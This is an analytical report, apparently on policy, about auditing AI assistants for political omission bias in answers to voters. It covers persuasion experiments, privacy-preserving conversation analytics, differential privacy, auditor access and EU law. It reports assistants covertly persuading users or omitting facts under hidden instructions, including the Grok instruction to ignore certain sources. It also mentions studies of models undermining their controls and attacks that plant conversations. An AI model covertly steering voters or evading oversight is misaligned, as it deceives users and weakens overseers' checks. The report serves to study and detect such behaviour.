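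The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's opinions vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert version would have shifted the result by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The uncertainty range for the 1-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

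Part of the explanation is that conversations rarely gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it do so, even after the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. But people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though they went on to have more persuasive conversations (1.87 on average, compared with 0.78). A passing mention is probably also much weaker than a sustained argument.

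This is reassuring about a company that wants to slip propaganda into recipes and homework, but less so about omission. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up its subject, while an assistant that leaves out electricity bills does so just when a voter asks about the measure. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, whereas users see no sign that a fact is missing.

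An earlier test on the same platform comes closer to testing omission. For nine days in July 2026, the researchers gave 4,423 participants a chatbot with one of two instructions for conversations about social media and mental health. One version was told to present benefits and harms evenly, and the other to argue for the benefits, search for supporting evidence and not volunteer any harms. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media, so most probably had a relevant conversation.

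The one-sided instruction moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to a statistically insignificant 0.03 after about nine weeks. It came mainly from participants becoming less likely to say that heavy use harms young people's mental health and that scientists agree social media is harmful. Their view of whether social media helps people stay in touch hardly changed. This is what one would expect if leaving out the harms caused much of the effect. However, the chatbot was also arguing for the benefits, so the result can't isolate the effect of omission, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

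A rough calculation shows what a 4-point gap could mean for the ballot measure. Suppose 100,000 people vote and 8% of them ask an assistant about it. Suppose also that the measure gains one vote for every ten people who read the electricity forecast, which is probably generous for a single fact. An assistant that includes the forecast in 50% of its answers instead of 54% would cost the measure

100,000 × 0.08 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 32 votes

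If it left the forecast out altogether, the measure would lose 432 votes. Only a very close result would turn on 32 votes.

Ballot measures may be more exposed than this suggests. Anthropic found that users asked Claude to help them compare options or choose how to vote far more often for ballot measures and judicial races than for better-known contests. Small effects also add up if an assistant favors the same side in many cities or on many subjects. Velez and colleagues point out that a company steering users in a general political direction would have to change answers on many topics, which would give auditors more chances to catch it.

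Small gaps are also worth looking for because one that appears overnight may be the first sign that someone has changed the assistant's instructions. Such a change is much easier to detect in the answers than in people's opinions. In the basic income experiment, 44% of the participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side, compared with less than 1% of those who used the unmodified version. Comparing a few hundred conversations from each version would probably have revealed the instruction, whereas its effect on opinion was barely detectable among 2,566 people.

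Velez and colleagues argue that outside observers could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. But observers can detect an omission only by comparing the text with a list of what it could have included. Their chatbot argued in opposite directions depending on each participant's view. An audit that averaged over all users would have found arguments on both sides, and one that used blank test accounts might have found none.

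For a single city's measure, a sensible target is probably to be able to detect a gap of 10 points. That takes about 385 relevant conversations per group with a perfect grader and about 600 with one that is 90% accurate. A company checking its own assistant across thousands of political subjects can pool far more data and should aim to detect gaps of 4 points or less. Auditors who find no significant gap also need to state how large a gap they could have missed. With 500 relevant conversations per group, the margin of error is about 6 points even before counting the grader's mistakes, so finding no significant gap would not rule out a gap of 4 points.

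## Counting across private conversations without reading them

Detecting a small gap can take millions of private conversations, and most people wouldn't want an auditor to read theirs. Some providers have therefore built tools in which a language model reads the conversations and people see only totals. The best documented is Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), which three outside institutions used in 2026 to study conversations with Claude.

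### How Anthropic Insights works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the original design, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) covers the version that outsiders used. The process has six steps:

1. The tool draws a random sample of conversations, about 250,000 for each of the outside studies.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set of questions written by the researchers, such as what task the user is working on. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. An ordinary program handles simple questions, such as how many messages the user sent.
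3. If a question has fixed answers, the tool counts them. If it is open-ended, the tool turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. The tool drops every group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still reveal something private.
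6. The researchers receive the descriptions and the counts, but never a conversation. For the outside studies, Anthropic's staff also read every description before releasing it.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 conversations they had invented in several languages, so they already knew the topics. It identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a manual check, only about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group.

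Anthropic warns that these figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. It did not validate questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behavior or a user's emotions, and it says nobody should cite the published accuracy in support of such results. An omission audit examines a model's behavior. Claude may well be good at checking whether an answer mentions the utility's forecast, which is a more factual matter than whether the answer is condescending, but the 94% doesn't show this. Claude can identify a conversation's topic from its gist, but the forecast may take up only a single sentence.

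### Why an absent fact forms no group

Suppose an auditor uses the tool to ask about each conversation, "What does the assistant tell the user about the measure?" Claude might write "explains the effects on taxes, jobs and electricity bills" for one conversation and "explains the effects on taxes and jobs" for another. The tool would probably put both in a group with a title like "Explaining the effects of local ballot measures". Even if it separated them, the second group's title would name taxes and jobs, because the tool describes each group by what its answers have in common. Someone reading the list of groups would have no reason to think of electricity.

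Asking Claude "What did the assistant leave out?" doesn't solve the problem. Every answer leaves something out, so Claude would name an omission in every conversation, and which one it named would depend on what it considers important. If Claude tends to overlook electricity bills when it answers questions, it could also overlook them when it looks for omissions.

With a reference list, the auditor can ask about each fact instead. Here are some fixed questions for the ballot measure, all with the possible answers yes, no and not applicable:

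| Question about each conversation | When the answer is "not applicable" |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the user ask about the city's data center measure? | Never |
| 2. Does the user bring up electricity costs before the assistant does? | The answer to 1 is no |
| 3. Does the user say that they support the measure? | The answer to 1 is no |
| 4. Does the user say that they oppose it? | The answer to 1 is no |
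| 5. Does the assistant say that the utility forecasts higher household bills if the data centers open? | The answer to 1 is no, or the answer to 2 is yes |
| 6. Is this forecast the first effect that the assistant mentions? | The answer to 5 is not yes |

The other nine facts each need their own versions of questions 2, 5 and 6. The inclusion rate is the number of yes answers to question 5 divided by the total number of yes and no answers. Suppose 1,000 conversations concern the measure, and in 150 of them the user brought up electricity first. If the assistant mentions the forecast in 425 of the other 850, the inclusion rate is 50%. Without the "not applicable" option, Claude would probably answer yes for most of the 150, and the rate could rise to 58%.

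The answers to questions 3 and 4 will often both be no, because most people don't state a position. Zu found a stated position in 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations. At that rate, an auditor would need about 9,400 conversations about the measure to find 770 with a stated position, enough for two groups of 385. People who state a position may also get different answers than people who don't.

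### Errors in the groups and in the answers

Fixed questions avoid several errors that Anthropic reports in open-ended groups. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, because Claude words its answers differently each time and there is often no single best way to divide them. A topic can be split across several groups or combined with other topics in one group. The tool also merges groups that are too small to release. A group's size may therefore change from one month to the next only because the tool drew the boundaries differently.

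The tool also puts each conversation in only one group per open-ended question, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. If a voter asks about a recipe and then about the ballot measure, the tool may count only the recipe. It would still find this conversation with a yes-or-no question about the measure.

The titles tend to be exaggerated. The tool's instructions slightly favor titles that clearly describe harmful behavior, which helps Anthropic find misuse but makes ordinary behavior sound worse. In Anthropic's examples, agreeing with a user becomes "uncritical sycophancy" and answering correctly without hedging becomes "overconfidence". An answer about the measure that skips one minor fact could end up under a title about misleading voters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is,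 and open-ended groups to explore what those categories contain.

Fixed questions can still force Claude to make a judgment without evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude toward running, and it might decide that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting still. A question about which side a voter is on could cause the same problem if it had no option for people who don't say. Claude might then classify everyone who asks about pollution as a supporter, and the inclusion gap would partly reflect differences between people who asked about pollution and people who asked about taxes.

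Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can look at the conversations. Anthropic had the outside researchers test their questions on WildChat, where they could check the results against the text, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. In one study, Anthropic removed all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them. A better test for the ballot measure would use conversations on the same subject that volunteers have donated and people have scored. It would also give the auditor the error rates needed to correct the totals.

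### What the privacy test found

The protections in Anthropic Insights depend on several imperfect filters all working. To check them, Anthropic wrote a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and be able to do. The attacker is a competent outsider who has all the published results, anything the public can find online, and the most capable AI models. Anthropic counts four outcomes as harms:

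- linking a particular person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it
- learning something sensitive about an identifiable person
- learning something sensitive about the members of a small group, such as one local congregation
- linking an organization to an activity it has not made public.

Anthropic gave this document and the results of the three outside studies to a team at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks, the team could not identify any user or cause any of the four harms. It did find one pattern outside the threat model. When many people use the same software tool, a group's description can repeat phrases unique to that tool. The team used such phrases to link one group to a popular open-source project with high confidence, but could not link the project's use to any person or organization. Anthropic plans to raise the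 minimum number of users per group substantially and to change how Claude writes the descriptions.

This is good evidence about those three sets of results but weaker evidence about an audit of one city's ballot measure, because the attacker would already know the place, the subject and roughly the date. Releasing only the counts from fixed questions would remove the pattern the Imperial team found, because the release would contain no descriptions that could repeat a distinctive phrase.

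In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that the test does not rule out leaks that an attacker causes by planting conversations. They produced such leaks in a local copy of the system, using invented medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what the attacker could gain.

Counts can also reveal suppressed results. If Anthropic reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, the remaining one must have shown high frustration, even if the tool left out that category because it was too small. Anthropic considers this a harm only if it leads to one of the four outcomes above.

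### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker knows. It limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a published result:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same limit applies in the other direction. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbor's conversation is in the data. The published results can raise that to at most 73% with ε = 1, or 51% with ε = 0.04. Many systems also allow a tiny probability, δ (delta), of exceeding the limit.

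The usual way to meet the limit is to add random noise to each count. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use noise from a distribution in which small values are the most likely. If one person can change a count by at most k, the noise has a standard deviation of about

√2 × k / ε

If each user can add up to ten conversations and ε is 1, this gives 1.41 × 10 / 1, or about 14 conversations. The noise is the same for groups of any size, so it distorts the results for small groups much more. The table compares this noise with sampling error for an inclusion rate near 50%. All figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

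| Conversations in the group | Noise, up to ten per user | Noise, one per user | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 385 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2,400 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

For the middle column of noise figures, the auditor keeps one randomly chosen conversation from each user. This loses little information, because repeated answers to the same person add little.

If the auditor instead keeps up to ten conversations per user, detecting a 4-point gap takes about 3,100 conversations per group rather than 2,400, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 780 rather than 385. A large audit by a provider can therefore handle the noise fairly easily, but an audit of one city needs twice as many conversations.

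Each additional count weakens users' privacy. To publish inclusion rates for all ten facts with a total ε of 1, the auditor can give each fact an ε of 0.1, which makes the noise ten times as large. With up to ten conversations per user, the standard deviation is then 141 conversations, or 6 points in a group of 2,400. With one conversation per user, it is 0.6 points. An auditor mainly interested in electricity bills could instead give that fact half of the total ε and split the rest among the other nine.

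### What current systems lose

Google has built several systems that give this guarantee for chat data. Urania groups conversations much as Anthropic Insights does, but it adds noise when forming the groups, measuring their size and counting keywords from a fixed list. A language model then describes each group from the keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so it can't repeat private details from them.

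Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a version without differential privacy, using a public collection of conversations. Urania captured 72% of the other version's topics in about 3,700 groups at the weakest privacy setting, and 8% in about 300 groups at the strictest. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5, much less strict than the ε of 1 in the example above.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically excludes certain types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. When they moved from the weakest setting to the next, the number of groups fell by 11%, but the share of topics captured fell from 72% to 46%. A language model that compared the two versions' descriptions of individual conversations still chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but readers can't tell from a well-written description whether other topics are missing.

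Two newer systems reduce the loss:

- Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, have a language model propose topics from common keywords and then sort the conversations into them. Under strict privacy the topics become broader, whereas Urania's groups become partly random. The method is more expensive, at about $175 for a large dataset compared with $40 for Urania, and it suppresses rare keywords by design.
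- Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, start from the questions that analysts want answered. Their system builds suitable categories and releases an artificial table with roughly the same patterns as the real data. At an ε of 1, a model that saw only the released results answered 63% of test questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% using Urania's results.

The comparison by Chen and colleagues is somewhat unfair to Urania, which helps people explore a collection and was not built to answer detailed questions. The reference answers also used the same three-level category structure as SHIP, which may have favored SHIP. Relaxing Urania's privacy to an ε of 10 raised its score only to 7%, so noise was not the main problem. SHIP scored 73% on questions about one attribute but 53% on questions about several. An inclusion gap involves at least two attributes, the voter's side and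 whether the answer mentions the fact.

SHIP also had trouble with sequences. When Chen and colleagues used it to record the order of topics in each conversation, the results leaned toward short sequences and lost the long ones, because nearly every long sequence was rare. Measuring emphasis bias by the full order of facts would raise the same problem, since ten facts can appear in more than 3.6 million orders and almost every one would be unique. Question 6 covers only whether the forecast comes first, which keeps the categories large enough to count.

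Most of these losses come from discovering topics or from preserving many relationships at once. An auditor with a frozen reference list doesn't need to do either and can add noise directly to a few counts. The main drawback of differential privacy is then the noise shown in the table above.

Google has already used fixed questions on a large scale. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove an object. The published statistics had a combined ε of at most 0.04. Noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests, and the researchers treat their other results as rough indications, partly because they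 couldn't check the model's answers against the conversations. The questions covered only what users asked for, whereas an omission audit would need to ask about the assistant's responses.

These guarantees protect each conversation separately, not a person's conversations as a whole. For someone with ten conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 becomes 0.4, which is still strict, but an ε of 1 becomes 10, which is very weak. Liu and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both leave protecting a whole person to future work. For a fixed count, the auditor can already do this by limiting how many conversations each person contributes.

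### Closed environments, secure enclaves and users' devices

Differential privacy limits what the published results reveal, but not who can see the conversations during the count. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace assistant in a closed Microsoft system that gave no person direct access to the raw data. Only totals could leave the system, after a privacy and compliance review, and each had to cover at least five users from five customer organizations. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule at OpenAI, where automated systems classified workplace messages and no researcher read individual ones.

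A minimum of five users doesn't prevent someone from learning about an individual by comparing totals. Suppose a company reports that four of six users read about electricity bills. One user then closes their account, and the company reports that three of the remaining five did. The person who left must have read about bills. Differential privacy would hide the difference by adding noise to the totals. Microsoft's review might catch such a case, but only if someone notices it.

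A secure enclave is a part of a processor that hides its data from the rest of the computer, and even from the computer's owner, while letting outsiders verify which program is running inside. According to Chen and colleagues, Google has combined enclaves with differential privacy. A language model summarizes records inside the enclave, and only noisy totals come out. An auditor could use this to confirm that the provider ran the agreed questions and nothing else, but not that the provider put in all the relevant conversations. If the provider left out the most one-sided answers, the count would be correct only for the conversations it included.

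Counting could also take place on users' own devices. In the simplest version, a program on each phone checks whether an answer mentioned the forecast, then reports the truth with a probability of 73% and the opposite with a probability of 27%. This corresponds to an ε of 1. Nobody can be sure what any one person's report means, but the auditor can correct the total. If 52% of the phones report yes, the estimated inclusion rate is

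(0.52 − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27) = 54%

The total is much noisier because every phone adds its own noise. Detecting a 4-point gap would take about 11,500 people per group, compared with about 2,400 if a central system added noise once to the total. Cryptography can reduce the extra noise by letting the phones combine their counts so that the server can recover only the sum.

On-device counting does little to protect an ordinary ChatGPT conversation from the provider, which already has a copy. It is more useful for an independent panel of volunteers, or for people who run a downloaded model at home and whose conversations researchers could not otherwise study. The grader model would have to be small enough to run on the person's phone or computer, and small models may miss more facts than large ones.

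| Method | Who or what reads the conversations | What limits leaks from the results | What an outside auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | Claude, on Anthropic's servers | Minimum group sizes and several reviews | The sample, and that Anthropic ran the agreed questions |
| Microsoft's closed environment | Automated classifiers | Minimum numbers of users and customers, and a review | The sample, and that Microsoft followed its rules |
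| Google's Urania | A language model, on Google's servers | Differential privacy for each conversation | The sample, and that Google added the stated noise |
| Secure enclave | A program that outsiders can verify | Differential privacy, if the program adds noise | That the provider supplied all the relevant conversations |
| Users' devices | A program on each device | Noise, added on each device or to the sum | That the participants resemble other users |

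### Whose biases disappear from the totals

Minimum group sizes and noise protect people who are easy to single out, but they also hide biases that affect small groups. Suppose 2,400 voters ask about the measure in English and 40 ask in Spanish. The forecast appears in 54% of the answers in English but only 20% of those in Spanish. If the tool drops groups with fewer than 50 conversations, it never publishes the Spanish figure. If it merges the two groups instead, the overall rate is 53.4%, which is so close to the English rate that the gap doesn't show.

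Noise alone might not have hidden the 34-point gap, depending on how many conversations each user could contribute. With up to ten per user, the noise in a group of 40 would have a standard deviation of 35 points, enough to hide the gap. With one per user, the standard deviation would be 3.5 points, less than the sampling error of about 6 points, and the gap would be clear.

For fixed categories such as English and Spanish, differential privacy doesn't require a minimum group size, because the noise already protects privacy. A minimum is necessary when a system discovers categories in the data, since the existence of a category could reveal that someone discussed an unusual subject. Tucker-Ray and colleagues still dropped groups with fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution. They also ranked a country on a feature only if more than 100 of its conversations had that feature, so a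 country with few such conversations was left out even if they made up a large share of its total.

Rare subjects disappear for the same reason. A sample of 250,000 conversations might contain only 12 about data center measures, so a minimum of 50 would hide the subject. The tool might merge those 12 with conversations about school bonds and judicial elections, and researchers then could not see an assistant's tendency to leave out electricity bills. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums will protect users better but remove more local subjects.

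Minimum group sizes also make it harder to find out why a gap exists. To separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers, an auditor has to divide conversations by the user's side and the kind of question. Two sides, two kinds of question and two languages make eight groups. If a tenth of 770 conversations are in Spanish, the four Spanish groups share 77 conversations, and at least three of them will fall below a minimum of 50. The auditor can then compare Spanish with English overall, but can't tell whether Spanish speakers asked narrower questions.

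A provider can recover some of this information by sampling extra conversations from small groups, or by pooling similar ballot measures from many cities. Pooling helps only if the bias is in the same direction everywhere, because opposite biases cancel out. The provider should also publish how many conversations the minimums removed, so that readers don't mistake a missing figure for an absence of bias.

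For groups that remain too small, the auditor can go back to scripted queries. Sending the question in Spanish a few hundred times reveals no one's private conversation, so the auditor can publish every result without setting a minimum group size or adding noise. The results can show whether the assistant tends to leave out the forecast, though not how many Spanish-speaking voters received an answer without it.

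## What outside auditors need to see, and who can grant or compel it

Anyone can send scripted queries to an assistant, but only its provider can count how many voters received an answer without the electricity forecast. An auditor must request access to get that number, and the request is easier to defend if it covers only the data needed for the count.

### The least access each question needs

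| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Who or what handles private conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant tend to leave out electricity bills? | The public product | Nobody |
| Did the fact drop out in the search or in the writing? | Retrieval traces for the auditor's own queries | Nobody |
| Why did the answers change last week? | Version history and the provider's instructions | Nobody |
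| How many voters ask about the measure, and in what style? | Totals by topic and type of question | A program counts them |
| How many voters' answers contained the forecast? | The right to pose counting questions | A grader model reads them |
| Would the same voters have received different answers if the assistant had thought they were on the other side? | Replays of real questions | A program resubmits the questions, and a grader model reads the new answers |
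| How often does the grader make mistakes? | The text of some conversations, in a secure room | A few people read them |

Version history, instructions and retrieval traces for scripted queries involve no private conversations, so a provider can't refuse to share them on the grounds of users' privacy.

A version history can be as simple as a dated list of changes to the model, the instructions and the search system. If the forecast's inclusion rate falls from 55% to 35% on a day when the provider changed only the instructions, the auditor knows to examine those first. Instructions can cause an omission directly. In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and said that an employee had added it without approval. Users caught this because they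 could get Grok to display its instructions. Without access to the instructions, an auditor would have seen only that certain sources never appeared.

Totals by type of question can turn a scripted audit into a rough estimate of what voters read. Suppose the forecast appears in 70% of answers to formally worded questions and 45% of answers to casual ones. If the provider reports that 90% of voters write casually, the weighted rate is

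0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 45% = 47.5%

The auditor learns this without seeing any private messages, but it is only an estimate because test accounts lack voters' memories and follow-up questions.

People need to read real conversations mainly to measure the grader's errors. Several hundred conversations per group may be enough. The provider can show them on a computer without an internet connection and let only the scores leave the room. It could also ask the users for permission first, though this might skew the sample.

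### Checking that the provider ran the agreed count

An auditor who receives only totals has to trust the provider's sample, grader and arithmetic. Four checks can reduce the need for that trust, though none removes it.

The auditor can plant test conversations whose content it already knows. This doesn't work well when the provider samples only a small share of its conversations at random. If a provider draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, an auditor who planted 1,000 can expect two or three of them to be in the sample. Planting is more useful when the provider screens all its conversations for a subject.

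Suppose volunteers use their own accounts to hold 300 conversations about a real data center measure in a village so small that almost nobody else will ask about it. They save the answers, and 180 contain the electricity forecast. The auditor then asks the provider for counts on twenty local measures, including the village's, without saying which one is the test.

| Provider's count for the village | Inclusion rate | Likely explanation |
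|---|---|---|
| 300 conversations, 180 with the forecast | 60% | The count is accurate |
| 240 conversations, 144 with the forecast | 60% | The screen missed a fifth of the conversations, evenly |
| 240 conversations, 170 with the forecast | 71% | The screen mostly missed answers without the forecast |
| 300 conversations, 225 with the forecast | 75% | The grader finds the forecast in answers that lack it |

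An auditor who wants to test a study by planting conversations needs the provider's agreement in advance, because an attacker can use the same method. Anthropic considers planting conversations to make a topic look larger a threat to the integrity of research, and it publishes the period a study covers only afterward. The auditor would have to know that period beforehand.

Auditors can also use planted conversations to check whether the provider removed awkward material from the sample. Before it learns the auditor's questions, the provider publishes a digital fingerprint of the full list of conversations, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. The auditor then chooses a random number that determines which conversations the program draws. Each volunteer can ask for proof that their own conversation is on the list. If the provider had removed 10% of conversations at random, the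 chance that 50 planted ones were all still on the list would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it had removed only the most one-sided answers, the volunteers would notice only if some of their own answers were one-sided.

Running the count again is a simpler check. If the conversations and questions are the same, the totals should barely change. If the provider instead draws two separate random samples of 2,400 relevant conversations each, inclusion rates near 50% should differ by less than 3 points about 95% of the time. A larger difference suggests something went wrong in the sampling or the grading. But a repeat run can't reveal an error that the provider makes in the same way both times.

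A second grader model, preferably from another company, can find some of those errors. A provider may not want to send private conversations to a competitor, but it can run a downloadable model on its own servers. Suppose the two graders check the same 2,400 answers:

| | Second grader finds the forecast | Second grader doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First grader finds the forecast | 1,080 | 120 |
| First grader doesn't | 240 | 960 |

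The inclusion rate is 50% with the first grader and 55% with the second. The two graders disagree about 360 answers, and people in the secure room should read those first. These people should also read a random sample of the other 2,040 answers, because two models trained on similar text may both miss the same vague wording.

Finally, the provider can log the code. The log should include the exact questions, the model that answered them and every run, including unreported ones. Otherwise a provider could try ten wordings of a question and publish only the result with the smallest gap. Auditors still have to trust the provider to keep the log accurately, so it works best with a secure enclave or an outside engineer who watches the run.

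### What Anthropic's pilot would have allowed

Anthropic's 2026 pilot is the closest existing example of a right to ask counting questions. The outside participants were a Stanford lab that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford lab that studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's usage data.

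The main terms were as follows:

- Anthropic chose the partners. It wanted expertise it lacked, and it picked groups that it already knew and trusted to cope with the rough edges of a pilot.
- Each group got one run on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations on Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic paid for the runs and left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers.
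- The partners wrote the questions, and Anthropic's staff helped them put these into a form the tool could run. They tested them on WildChat.
- Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information and research accuracy. The partners could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company.
- Anthropic's staff removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study's open-ended results, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations. They gave the partners a reason each time. Where users had broken the rules, they withheld only descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards.
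- The partners had about 60 days to analyze the results and share a first draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described the method, and later released the same data to the public.

These terms are fairly good for independence. An omission audit could have asked a yes-or-no question about each of the ten facts. The tool tallies fixed answers, and the Oxford study already covered Claude's behavior, such as when it refused or disagreed. The auditor could have published a large inclusion gap without Anthropic's approval, and sixty days is plenty of time to analyze a few dozen totals. The auditor could also have compared answers before and after an update, because METR's sample spanned a model release.

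But the sample would have been far too small, with perhaps a dozen conversations about data center measures. Anthropic's description of the pilot mentions criteria for selecting conversations, so a topic filter may be possible. To find 770 relevant conversations, enough for two groups of 385, the filter would have to search about 15 million. If the auditor could use only conversations in which voters state their position, and these were as rare as in WildChat, the filter would have to search nearly 190 million.

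Time would also have been an obstacle. Anthropic began working with the partners in February and published the first results in August. A city measure drafted in summer would have gone to a vote before an audit of that length finished.

The auditor also couldn't have measured the grader's errors properly. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions over several weeks, but the partners couldn't because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat, their only practice material, ends in 2025. METR partly made up for this on its own topic by comparing Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take with known times from an earlier study. An auditor studying omissions could similarly use donated conversations that people have scored.

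The terms also did not include retrieval traces or replays. The auditor could have learned that opponents' answers mention the forecast less often, but not whether the search, the memory or the voters' own questions caused the difference. Each study drew its own sample, and Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy assessment before running several studies on the same sample. That would make it harder for a second auditor to repeat a study.

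A company can reasonably choose partners it knows for a first trial, but this is a poor way to choose who checks it for political bias. Even a rigorous auditor will have trouble convincing skeptics that the company didn't pick them for their views. An independent panel could instead choose among qualified applicants, or draw lots if there were too many.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company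 can't veto publication.

METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge it themselves.

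OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine how well OpenAI's models follow human intentions, as well as the company's safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but also objects that the pilot is more restrictive than Altman promised.

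None of this work covers omission in answers to voters. The six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's work comes closest, because it will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation. But its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to models, internal tests and transcripts from training and testing, not to users' conversations.

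Transluce's staff can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. That access would be valuable to an auditor looking for omissions. If the chain of thought mentions the utility's forecast and the answer doesn't, the model had the fact and left it out. The model may still have taken the forecast into account if the chain of thought doesn't mention it, since models don't always write down the facts they use.

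Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can complain to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access and forbids publication of results about models it hasn't released. That last restriction hardly matters for voters, because they use released models.

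### What European law can compel

A company can end a voluntary program at any time, but the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines, gives regulators and researchers rights that don't depend on the company's consent. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159 million for ChatGPT.

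The designation gives OpenAI several more duties, including assessing and reducing the systemic risks of its service, such as risks to elections. If it fails to comply, it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Two articles of the law matter most for outside auditors.

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. But the auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties, so OpenAI could pass with a careful assessment of election risks even if ChatGPT often left out one side's facts. The company also hires the auditors, although the law limits their other business with it.

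Article 40 covers access to data and gives three groups different rights:

- Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance, and an explanation of how the company's algorithms work.
- Vetted researchers can request data that isn't public if it helps them study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They apply to the regulator in the country where the service is established, which for ChatGPT is Ireland.
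- Other researchers who meet some of these conditions, including people at nonprofits, can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. This helps a lot with social media posts but much less with an assistant, whose answers are mostly private.

OpenAI has 15 days to object to a vetted researcher's request. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. It is unclear how this would work for an omission audit. Existing chat logs are clearly data, but OpenAI might be allowed to provide a new count of how many answers mention electricity bills instead. A replay produces new answers, so OpenAI could argue that a right to data doesn't cover them. The Commission can go further and order access to a company's databases and algorithms.

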